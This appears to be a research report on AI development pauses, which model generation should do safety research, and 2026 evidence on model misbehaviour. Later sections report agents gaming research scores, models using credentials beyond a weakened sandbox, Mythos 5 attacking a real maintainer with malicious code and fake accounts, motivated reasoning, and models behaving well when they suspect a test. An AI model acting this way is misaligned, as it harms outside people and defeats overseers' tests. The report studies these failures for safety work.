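The older-model rule slows the laboratory most when its newest models are furthest ahead of its older ones. That happens late in development, when progress is fast and the current model is already dangerous. If safety research achieves nothing, the extra months add only risk, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to about 92 percent.

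The early pauses help even when research achieves nothing, because computing power keeps growing while the laboratory waits with a weak model, and the laboratory then passes through the dangerous stages faster. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while it lasts and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. This result depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could make matters worse.

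Gan's older-model rule limits capability research but leaves the newest model in use for other purposes, so that model's state hazard keeps accumulating. The rise of 16.8 points therefore isn't evidence against giving safety research to an older model during a pause, when capability research has stopped and the developer may be able to switch the newest model off.

### Waiting before deployment

Binder's model gave the threshold b/(b + k) for deploying a superintelligent system. Bostrom summarises the general rule behind it, which is that the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, b. If the chance of success is 80 percent and rises by one percentage point a month, it is growing by 1.25 percent a month, and waiting is worthwhile as long as b is lower than that.

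Binder's rule is close to Gan's. If A is the hazard still ahead, the chance of success is e^(−A). Research that lowers A by a proportion m each month raises that chance by a proportion mA each month, so Binder's rule is to wait while mA is greater than b. Gan's rule replaces b with w, the hazard of the current model, but a developer in a pause faces both hazards.

Bostrom's simplest model has the same structure, but it counts the ordinary deaths of people alive today as a cost of waiting. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average and that a successful superintelligence would extend this to 1,400. The annual death rate is therefore d₀ = 2.5 percent before and d₁ = 0.07 percent after. If safety work makes the risk of a launch decay at rate k, his formula implies launching when that risk reaches

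(d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + k).

For a system that starts with a 50 percent risk of killing everyone, the formula gives these waiting times.

| Fall in risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Waits are longest when safety progress is moderately slow. If progress is very slow, people die before the delay achieves much, and if it is very fast, the risk soon becomes small.

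Counting ordinary deaths greatly shortens the wait. If a background extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year replaces those deaths, and the rate of safety progress stays at 10 percent, Binder's threshold falls from 19 percent to about 0.9 percent and the wait grows from 9 years to about 38. A developer that wants only to avoid ruin should therefore not use Bostrom's waiting times, although it can use the structure of his models.

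### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom next lets the speed of safety progress vary. Progress is moderate until artificial general intelligence exists. He expects a burst of progress at that point, lasting weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress. Progress then returns to roughly its earlier pace for several years and finally becomes very slow.

In Bostrom's model, the best plan usually includes a pause of months or a few years after the system exists. If the decision-maker also controls the speed of development, it is often best to build the system quickly so that the rapid safety gains start sooner.

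The advice assumes that safety research becomes much more productive once the system exists. Otherwise there would be no reason to hurry towards it. It also assumes that the gains slow down after a year or so, or the pause should be longer, and that each year of delay does harm, mostly through deaths from ordinary causes.

The assumption that matters most for the choice of tier is that an undeployed system adds little danger. In the basic model, catastrophe happens only at launch. Bostrom also considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist, which shortens the best pause. But his example, a doubling of the death rate, adds only about 0.2 percent a month, while holding the current model at month 15.9 of Gan's scenario carries a risk of about 8 percent a month.

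By Gan's numbers, a month of pause at month 15.9 would be worth as much as one at the start only if safety research had become about 2.5 times as productive. If confinement made the model harmless, 1.5 times would be enough. In the version where productivity triples by the end, it reaches 1.9 times its starting level by month 15.9. A late month would then be worth more than an early one if containment is excellent, but less if the current model is as dangerous as Gan assumes.

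Studying the newest model in confinement while an older one does the research would bring only part of these gains. Nobody knows how much of the rapid progress Bostrom describes would come from studying the system and how much from using it as a researcher.

### Letting tests decide when to stop

A developer that fixes its waiting time in advance makes no use of what it learns while waiting. In another version of his model, Bostrom assumes that the new system's initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Researchers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and it fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk.

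Before any test, the average risk is 50 percent. If we ignore the safety progress between tests, a single pass lowers the estimate to about 20 percent, because the most dangerous systems would almost certainly have failed. The test is much worse at distinguishing between moderate risks. A system with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent of the time and one with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent, so a pass is weak evidence of which one the developer has.

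In Bostrom's simulations, the best policy is to launch soon if the system keeps passing tests and to wait if it keeps failing. This always does better than ignoring the tests, by shortening the wait or lowering the risk at launch. The advantage disappears if the decision-makers have already committed to a launch date. It also depends on dangerous systems failing tests in proportion to their danger, which wouldn't be true of a system that behaved well only when it recognised a test.

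A developer could use the same kind of policy to choose a tier, starting with the older model and moving safety research to the newer one as it passes tests. The number of passes required would depend on the starting estimate, the quality of the tests and the value of speed.

### The main objection to Bostrom's timing

Much of the case for a short wait is that people would die during a longer one. Medicine might save them without superintelligence, so Bostrom also models the death rate falling suddenly, when the system first exists, to the level he expects after a successful launch. This makes the best pause longer, but not dramatically so if people discount the future at 3 percent a year. At 1.5 percent, waits become long when the initial risk is high.

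This reply shows that short waits don't depend entirely on ordinary deaths. But with deaths nearly eliminated, the waits stay short largely because of the 3 percent discount rate, and also because safety progress slows after the first year or so. Someone who isn't impatient for the benefits has less reason to accept the conclusion.

The analysis also leaves out future generations, because Bostrom chose to consider only the interests of people alive now. He says that existential risk becomes a central concern on a view that includes everyone who might ever live, and he leaves that view for later work. He cites his own 2003 argument that, on such a view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk.

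### Rival laboratories as background hazard

In the simulations so far, one decision-maker controls the timing. With several companies, most of the danger may come from other companies' models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) puts three equal laboratories into the 75 percent scenario, each contributing a third of the hazard. If one laboratory stopped and eliminated its own hazard while the other two continued at full speed, the cumulative hazard would still be 0.92, which gives a 60 percent probability of catastrophe.

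Each laboratory also has less reason to wait than the industry as a whole. If all three acted together to maximise their joint value, they would accept a month of delay for a 0.0025 reduction in cumulative hazard. A racing laboratory requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the hazard it causes and fears losing the market to a competitor. A common rule would lengthen development from 18 to 69 months and lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 6 percent. Gan sets the strength of competition to make the laboratories race at the speed the scenario assumes, so the 33-fold difference mostly follows from that assumption.

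### A rival country

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind the leader and makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader's work. When the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

The rival's effect on total risk depends heavily on whether its dangerous development ends once the other country finishes, perhaps because the winner can defend against it, or continues until the rival finishes too.

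| Leader's policy while the rival races | Catastrophe if danger ends with the first to finish | Catastrophe if the rival's danger continues |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |
| Fixed shares: 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Capability research uses older models | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling | 97% | 99% |

Using older models for capability research lowers the risk from the leader's own development from 75 to 68 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 65 percent. But in the scenario where the danger ends once the first developer finishes, both measures raise the total risk, because they delay the leader near the end and give the rival time to reach the most dangerous capabilities too.

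The rival adds no hazard during a 12-month pause at the start, because Gan counts the rival's hazard only from the Automated Coder milestone, which the rival takes the whole 12 months to reach. In this scenario, background hazard from the rival is zero at first and then climbs steeply, so a constant b would approximate it poorly.

If both countries agree to pause, one of them could secretly resume. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the later a secret programme starts, the faster it could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months for a programme started at the beginning of the agreement, 8.6 for one started after a year and 5.7 for one started after two years. The other country therefore has less time to notice and respond, and the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes more expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost to both sides after 18.9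 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

Those dates depend on invented values for what each country stands to gain. If the dates were right, they would matter for the choice of tier. The oldest of the three invented tiers needs 24 months for its 24 units of research, so the research would be unfinished when the agreement failed. The middle tier would have finished after eight months.

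Without an agreement, a rival's hazard counts towards the background hazard, b, only if finishing sooner reduces it, for example because the rival uses the results. If the rival's hazard continues to the end, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94 percent probability of catastrophe. If the rival adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the probability falls to 47 percent. A faster tier would then lower the background hazard by getting safety methods to the rival earlier.

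## Experiments: how much safety research each generation can do

In Gan's simulations, building a stronger model before pausing helped mainly when that model made safety research more productive and early knowledge faded. A developer choosing a tier likewise needs to know how throughput, r, differs between its models. Two experiments from Anthropic's fellowship programme measured how well AI agents do particular safety research tasks. Internal company records cover a wider range of work but provide less information about safety.

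### Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6

People may one day have to train models more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, simulates this problem with a small model as the teacher and a larger one as the student. The teacher labels examples, often wrongly, and the researcher looks for a way to make the student do as well as it would with correct labels. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches a student trained on correct labels.

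Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on the task of predicting which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days and reached 0.97. They worked for a total of 800 agent-hours, and the model use and computing power cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

Each copy had its own sandbox, shared its findings on a forum, and started from a different, deliberately vague research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that copies without assigned directions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about triple the human score. Running nine copies of a model therefore doesn't necessarily produce nine times the work of one.

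The agents also tried to game the score in ways the researchers had not predicted. On a mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On a coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct labels. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

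The methods transferred unevenly to new problems. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics and made coding worse. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which is within the noise. They tested only one method this way and suspect that they adapted it poorly.

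A developer could get very different values of r from this experiment, depending on how it measures output. The agents closed nearly the whole gap on the original benchmark in five days. They produced no methods shown to improve a production model, though that result comes from a single attempt.

### Ten faults and Claude Opus 4.8

Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, a broader task in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Teams of five agents had up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten faults in a small open model. The faults included deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's mistaken belief.

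Each proposed method could train the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator rejected it if the trained model clearly lost general ability. The agents never saw the test questions. (This is the study, mentioned earlier, in which a monitor flagged some runs for possible cheating.)

For each of the ten faults, the best method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents hadn't worked on. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. But the gains were often partial. On sycophancy, the best method closed 26 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

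For the human comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a researcher. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 scored attempts.

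Some of their other results suggest that benchmark progress overstates useful progress:

- When a team optimised against a single benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 71 percent of the gap there. On two related benchmarks, it closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the other worse.
- In a separate audit of prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, a middling method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. On deception, the winner did no better than a middling method.
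- The trained models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten main runs, by roughly 10 to 12 points in five of them. The ability check let this through because the drops were within its margin of error.

Extra time also brought smaller and smaller gains. On average, a team reached 80 percent of its final score in the first quarter of its run. Under the square-root assumption used earlier for workload, a quarter of the work would give half the output, so returns diminished faster here. That comparison is rough, because a score with a ceiling has to flatten eventually and running longer isn't the same as adding copies. Still, a week-long run on a 72-billion-parameter model produced its best method 80 hours before the end, and the next 112 attempts didn't improve on it.

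### A weaker model improving a stronger one

One part of the August study comes closer to the choice a developer faces in a pause. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten faults in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one scored 65 percent on alignment, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8.

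This is encouraging for the older-tier option because it suggests that a developer doesn't always need its strongest model to improve its strongest model. But the two models were close in capability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Sonnet 5 also chose among its attempts using the same audit that produced the final score, so 65 percent may be somewhat too high. And a good score on an audit of known faults doesn't show that the stronger model is safe to deploy.

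### Records of AI research in general

Company records cover all AI research, including capabilities work, so they don't measure r. But they can show how quickly agents are taking over research tasks and where people are still needed.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. Agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

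OpenAI's November report of the same name estimated how often agents finish a task without any help. As EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks that take four to eight. Success rates varied even more by kind of task. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing code to serve models.

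OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they hand to agents, so these figures don't isolate improvement in the models. Even a real doubling of the success rate needn't double research output. Suppose that 100 tasks would take a person three hours each, that checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and that a person redoes every failure from scratch. At a 23 percent success rate, the tasks take 281 human hours. At 46 percent they take 212, so output per human hour rises by only about a third.

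Contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI, counted in workweeks, grew 77 percent from January to September. The company attributed this to new hires, staff moving into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Because the figure measures where people put their effort, a developer couldn't use it to show that models had become more capable.

The evaluation nonprofit METR studied Anthropic from the inside and mainly found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR thinks AI's own contribution probably explains most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent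 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues that OpenAI's charts should lower confidence in METR's estimate. Researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had risen enough to suggest an eightfold productivity gain. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

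The agents may still have achieved something, since the experiments may have become better or larger. But code is clearly a poor unit for r. Thomas Kwa points out that if research needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding can increase the amount of code only up to a limit, which is double if coding originally took half of researchers' time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that researchers are now producing a lot of code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing, or that the agents have sped up much of the other work too.

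Asking researchers doesn't settle how much safety research each generation can do. In its May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

### Why nobody can yet calculate a throughput ratio

Dividing the Opus 4.8 results by the Opus 4.6 results would be meaningless because the two experiments used different problems and scoring methods, and the agents trained different models and had different amounts of time. Sonnet 5 worked on another target, which no other model attempted. None of these studies tested successive generations on the same safety task under the same conditions.

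The OpenAI figures can't fill the gap either, because they compare months in which the models, the tools and the choice of tasks may all have changed. Progress on AI research in general may also be a poor proxy for progress on safety. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes a finding that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, underperforms on safety research tasks. If a newer model can be strong in general but weak on safety research, a developer that inferred r from general benchmarks would overrate the model.

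In the missing experiment, a developer would give each tier the same safety tasks, computing power and deadline, and have reviewers judge the results without knowing which tier produced them. The developer would vary the number of copies, because r depends on workload, and would also have to repeat each run. When Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' working environment one at a time, the differences were smaller than the variation between repeats of the same run.

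Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle for scored tasks. Five agents working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960 in model use. Running three tiers once on each of the ten faults would therefore cost about $29,000, plus the computing power for training and the reviewers' time. Testing the tiers on tasks without a score would cost much more, because people would have to establish the right answers.

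### When more research does not mean more safety

Bowkis and colleagues argue that convincing research can lead a developer to trust an unsafe successor. This affects what r should count. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones that lack clear criteria for success. People do some fuzzy tasks well, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a strong one.

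According to Bowkis and colleagues, these tasks are more common in alignment than in capability research, where a researcher can train a model, measure it and try again. Alignment research lacks safe trials of this kind, which have often corrected bad judgement in science. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed light travelled through an invisible ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds.

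Human researchers make such errors too, but the paper gives several reasons to expect AI errors to be harder to catch. An agent may make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as choosing a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Its arguments may become too difficult for people to follow, and it can produce so much that reviewers hurry. If agents start designing the measures that other agents optimise against, a flaw in one measure will affect everything built on it.

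The earlier example of ten papers with one shared assumption showed how correlated errors can defeat a safety assessment. Correlation also limits what a faster tier can add. As an illustration, suppose a developer averages n estimates of the same risk, all with errors of the same typical size. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, standard statistics gives the average the precision of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

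independent estimates.

| Number of estimates | Worth if errors are independent | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 80 | 80 | 9.0 | 4.8 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 5 |

If estimates have a correlation of 0.2, a tier that produces 80 of them instead of 10 adds only a third to their combined worth. Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than those 80. A developer might therefore gain more from varying its methods, or from giving part of the work to a differently trained model, than from moving to a faster tier. An older tier from the same company has different weights, but it may share much of its training data, so it would be only partly independent.

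Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents better at hard-to-check work. Developers could train them on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over, but they would struggle to measure whether it had. They could also split a difficult judgement into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it. Some of the pieces would still need judgement, and existing methods don't cover how to combine pieces whose errors are correlated.

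### How far objective tests answer the argument

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment work avoids this problem because fixes can be tested on a benchmark instead of being judged by a fallible person. Their argument is largely convincing for the ten faults they studied. Agents can try hundreds of methods, a computer can discard the bad ones, and people need to inspect only the best, so human checking hardly limits throughput on such tasks.

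People still have to decide which benchmarks to use and what a good score implies, and the single-benchmark result shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. The tests also aren't fully independent of the researcher. In the main experiments, Opus 4.8 both proposed the methods and monitored them for cheating, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 conducted and judged the final audits. A blind spot common to Claude models could affect all three steps.

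Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to open-ended research. Some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each test is slow. Alignment progress could then fall behind capability progress even if agents remained excellent at improving benchmark scores.

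Wen and colleagues reply more ambitiously that if agents found a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision, developers could use it to train agents on fuzzier problems. The methods would first have to transfer reliably, and the coding and Sonnet 4 results show that they don't yet.

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move from having ideas to designing good evaluations. Current models seem to be poor at this. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR in November, as reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, even though performance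 on checkable tasks kept improving exponentially.

If no available tier can design a useful evaluation, r for that task is zero for every tier. People then have to design the evaluation themselves, and a faster model shortens only the rest of the programme.

### Counting only results that survive checking

Because r counts only useful research, it depends on human checking as well as on output. Suppose a tier produces x results a month, reviewers can check C of them, and a fraction u of those checked turn out to be correct and usable. Then

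r = u × (the smaller of x and C).

Once x exceeds C, a faster tier adds nothing unless its results are better or quicker to check. If a stronger model's arguments take longer to check, C falls and r can fall too.

Automatic tests may overstate u. METR (2025) had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet make changes to real software projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests 38 percent of the time, but none of the work that people reviewed was ready to use as it stood. That model is long out of date, so its results are a poor guide to current tiers, but the gap between passing a test and being usable remains relevant. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes more recent case studies in which agents rewrote scientific software. One program's main computing step ran almost 100 times faster, but the agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct, and they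 often presented faulty code with full confidence.

Checking is sometimes quick. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They expect checking to get harder if developers train agents only for good outcomes, because the agents' ideas may no longer be easy to understand.

The limit on checking can change which tier is safest. In the example with three invented tiers and 24 units of research, the newest tier produces eight units a month and the middle tier produces three. Suppose reviewers can check only four units a month. The middle tier is unaffected, but the newest now needs six months to finish the research instead of three. The next table shows the probability of ruin.

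| Tier and working arrangement | Background hazard 0.5% a month | Background hazard 2% a month |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 5.4% | 16.1% |
| Newest, with no limit on checking | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| Newest, switched off whenever reviewers are behind | 8.6% | 16.5% |
| Newest, left running for all six months | 13.9% | 21.3% |

At the higher background hazard, the newest tier is clearly the best choice without a limit on checking, but slightly worse than the middle tier with one. It becomes the best choice again only if reviewers can check more than about 4.1 units a month, roughly half of what it produces. A developer facing this limit could hire and train more reviewers, or choose research with objective tests, before deciding that it needs its most dangerous model.

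## What tests and incidents show about the danger of each generation

The examples with three invented tiers assumed that a faster model is more dangerous per month of use. If newer models were safer as well as faster, there would be no trade-off, and a developer should run its newest tier. The tests and incidents of 2026 don't settle whether newer models are safer. On one large test, OpenAI's models behaved worse with each generation, while Anthropic's got much worse and then much better.

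### Leaving a weakened sandbox

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported tests of several models in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic had weakened the sandbox on purpose. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5 and 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. Pogorelec (2026) covered the release in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

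The most useful comparison is between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, because they belong to the same line of models. The rate fell more than twelvefold from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. Opus 5.5 comes from a different line, and its rate is almost the same as Mythos 5.2's. In 1,000 scenarios, the two models would differ by only two cases, 33 against 31.

A more capable model doesn't always behave worse, since capability rose while the rate of misbehavior fell. METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. (Fable and Mythos models with the same number are the same model with different safeguards.) Mythos 5.2 also rediscovered 89.6 percent of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

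However, the test only measures how often a model uses an opening that somebody left for it, not how often it could escape a sound sandbox, which probably increases with capability. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic rates the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from the model as low, and Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

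### Cheating on tasks

Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026. The tracker shows how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

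These five rates are weak evidence about differences between generations, because most of the comparisons are between developers, which train their models differently. The table includes two Google models with an eightfold gap between their rates, but one is a Flash model, Google's name for its smaller, faster models, so the gap may reflect size as well as generation. A developer choosing among its own tiers needs rates for models of similar size from its own series. The table does show that a highly capable model can cheat rarely, since the two strongest models have the lowest rates.

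Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and The Decoder reported that every frontier model in the study tried it. AISI counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules forbid. An automated monitor checks each run but can miss cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. This makes tiers harder to compare, because if a stronger model cheats in ways that are harder to spot, its measured rate can fall while its true rate stays the same.

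### AISI's incident with Mythos 5

In July 2026, AISI was testing whether models could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network, under deliberately permissive conditions that included open internet access and some safety filters turned off. Models took 19 unsanctioned actions against outsiders in 10 of 122 runs, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts the number of affected Mythos 5 runs at nine out of 43, or 21 percent, which leaves one affected run among the other 79.

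In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as simulated. To find out whether this belief explained the attack, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the run from just before the malicious submission. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test into the model's running summary of its earlier work. They let the model continue with simulated responses, so that nothing reached the internet. Separately, they asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

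After about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Several newer and older models had the same problem. Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it so often suspected it was in a simulation.

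### A hundred other scenarios

One incident could be a fluke, so the same team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. The table lists each developer's models roughly in order of release.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for holding back in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
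| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

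OpenAI's rate rises with each generation, while Anthropic's jumps from 8 to 60 percent and then falls almost to zero. A developer that assumed a steady relationship between capability and misconduct, like the hazard elasticity η in the earlier formulas, would have been badly wrong about at least one of these series.

The reasons in the last column matter to the case for older models. GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, but mostly because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Opus 4.8 held back for similar reasons and often ran out of working memory, so its rate might be higher in longer tests. A model that behaves well because obstacles stop it is still safe as long as they remain. But a developer may remove them by giving the model a research job inside the company, with broad access to code and computers.

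The same model can also behave very differently on two tests. Mythos 5.1 attacked in 0.3 percent of these runs and GPT-5.5 in none, but both attacked frequently in the replays. The replays began with an attack already under way, which probably made the models much more likely to attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 used a form of motivated reasoning. They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated, such as inferring from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer must be an AI. Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model they tested, including less capable Anthropic models, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. Every invalid argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue its task.

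That habit could be dangerous even in a safety researcher that never attacks anyone, because favouring whatever conclusion finishes the job would add to the undetected mistakes in its research. However, the tests covered only cybersecurity challenges, so it is still unclear whether the habit extends to safety research.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised the possibility in only 2 percent of the simulated challenges. AISI's December 2026 study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered it in 96 percent of cases.

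To see why this weakens the evidence, suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehaves at a rate m when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a fraction t of runs, the rate that testers observe is

(1 − t)m.

If a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, its observed misbehaviour rate understates how often it misbehaves in situations it takes to be real. When it suspects a test in 2 percent of runs, the two rates are almost exactly the same. When it suspects a test in 96 percent of runs, the second rate is 25 times the observed one, so a model that misbehaves in 1 percent of test runs would misbehave in a quarter of the situations it took to be real. Suspicion also makes clean results weaker evidence. A thousand clean runs would normally rule out, at 95 percent confidence, misbehaviour rates above 0.3 percent. If the model took only 40 of those runs to be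 real, they rule out only rates above about 7 percent.

That is close to the worst case, since a model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and may behave just as well when the thought doesn't occur to it. But Järviniemi and colleagues read the replays and found that models which suspected an alignment evaluation generally didn't attack. They conclude that greater awareness, rather than better alignment, could explain the improvement since Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about how much credit training deserves.

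A model that always suspects a test may also behave well in routine real use, but this protection would fail if something convinced the model that the situation was real. A rare chance to do serious damage might convince it, and no test can reproduce that situation exactly.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. If it believed no real person was involved, its 32 percent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such attacks as important evidence of misalignment, because Mythos 5 wrongly reached the same belief about a real person. On this view, bad conduct under suspicion is much stronger evidence against a model than good conduct is in its favour.

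*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems may decline. If it does decline, testers will know less about each new tier when a developer has to decide whether to run it, whether or not the tier is more dangerous.

### OpenAI's July incident and its pauses

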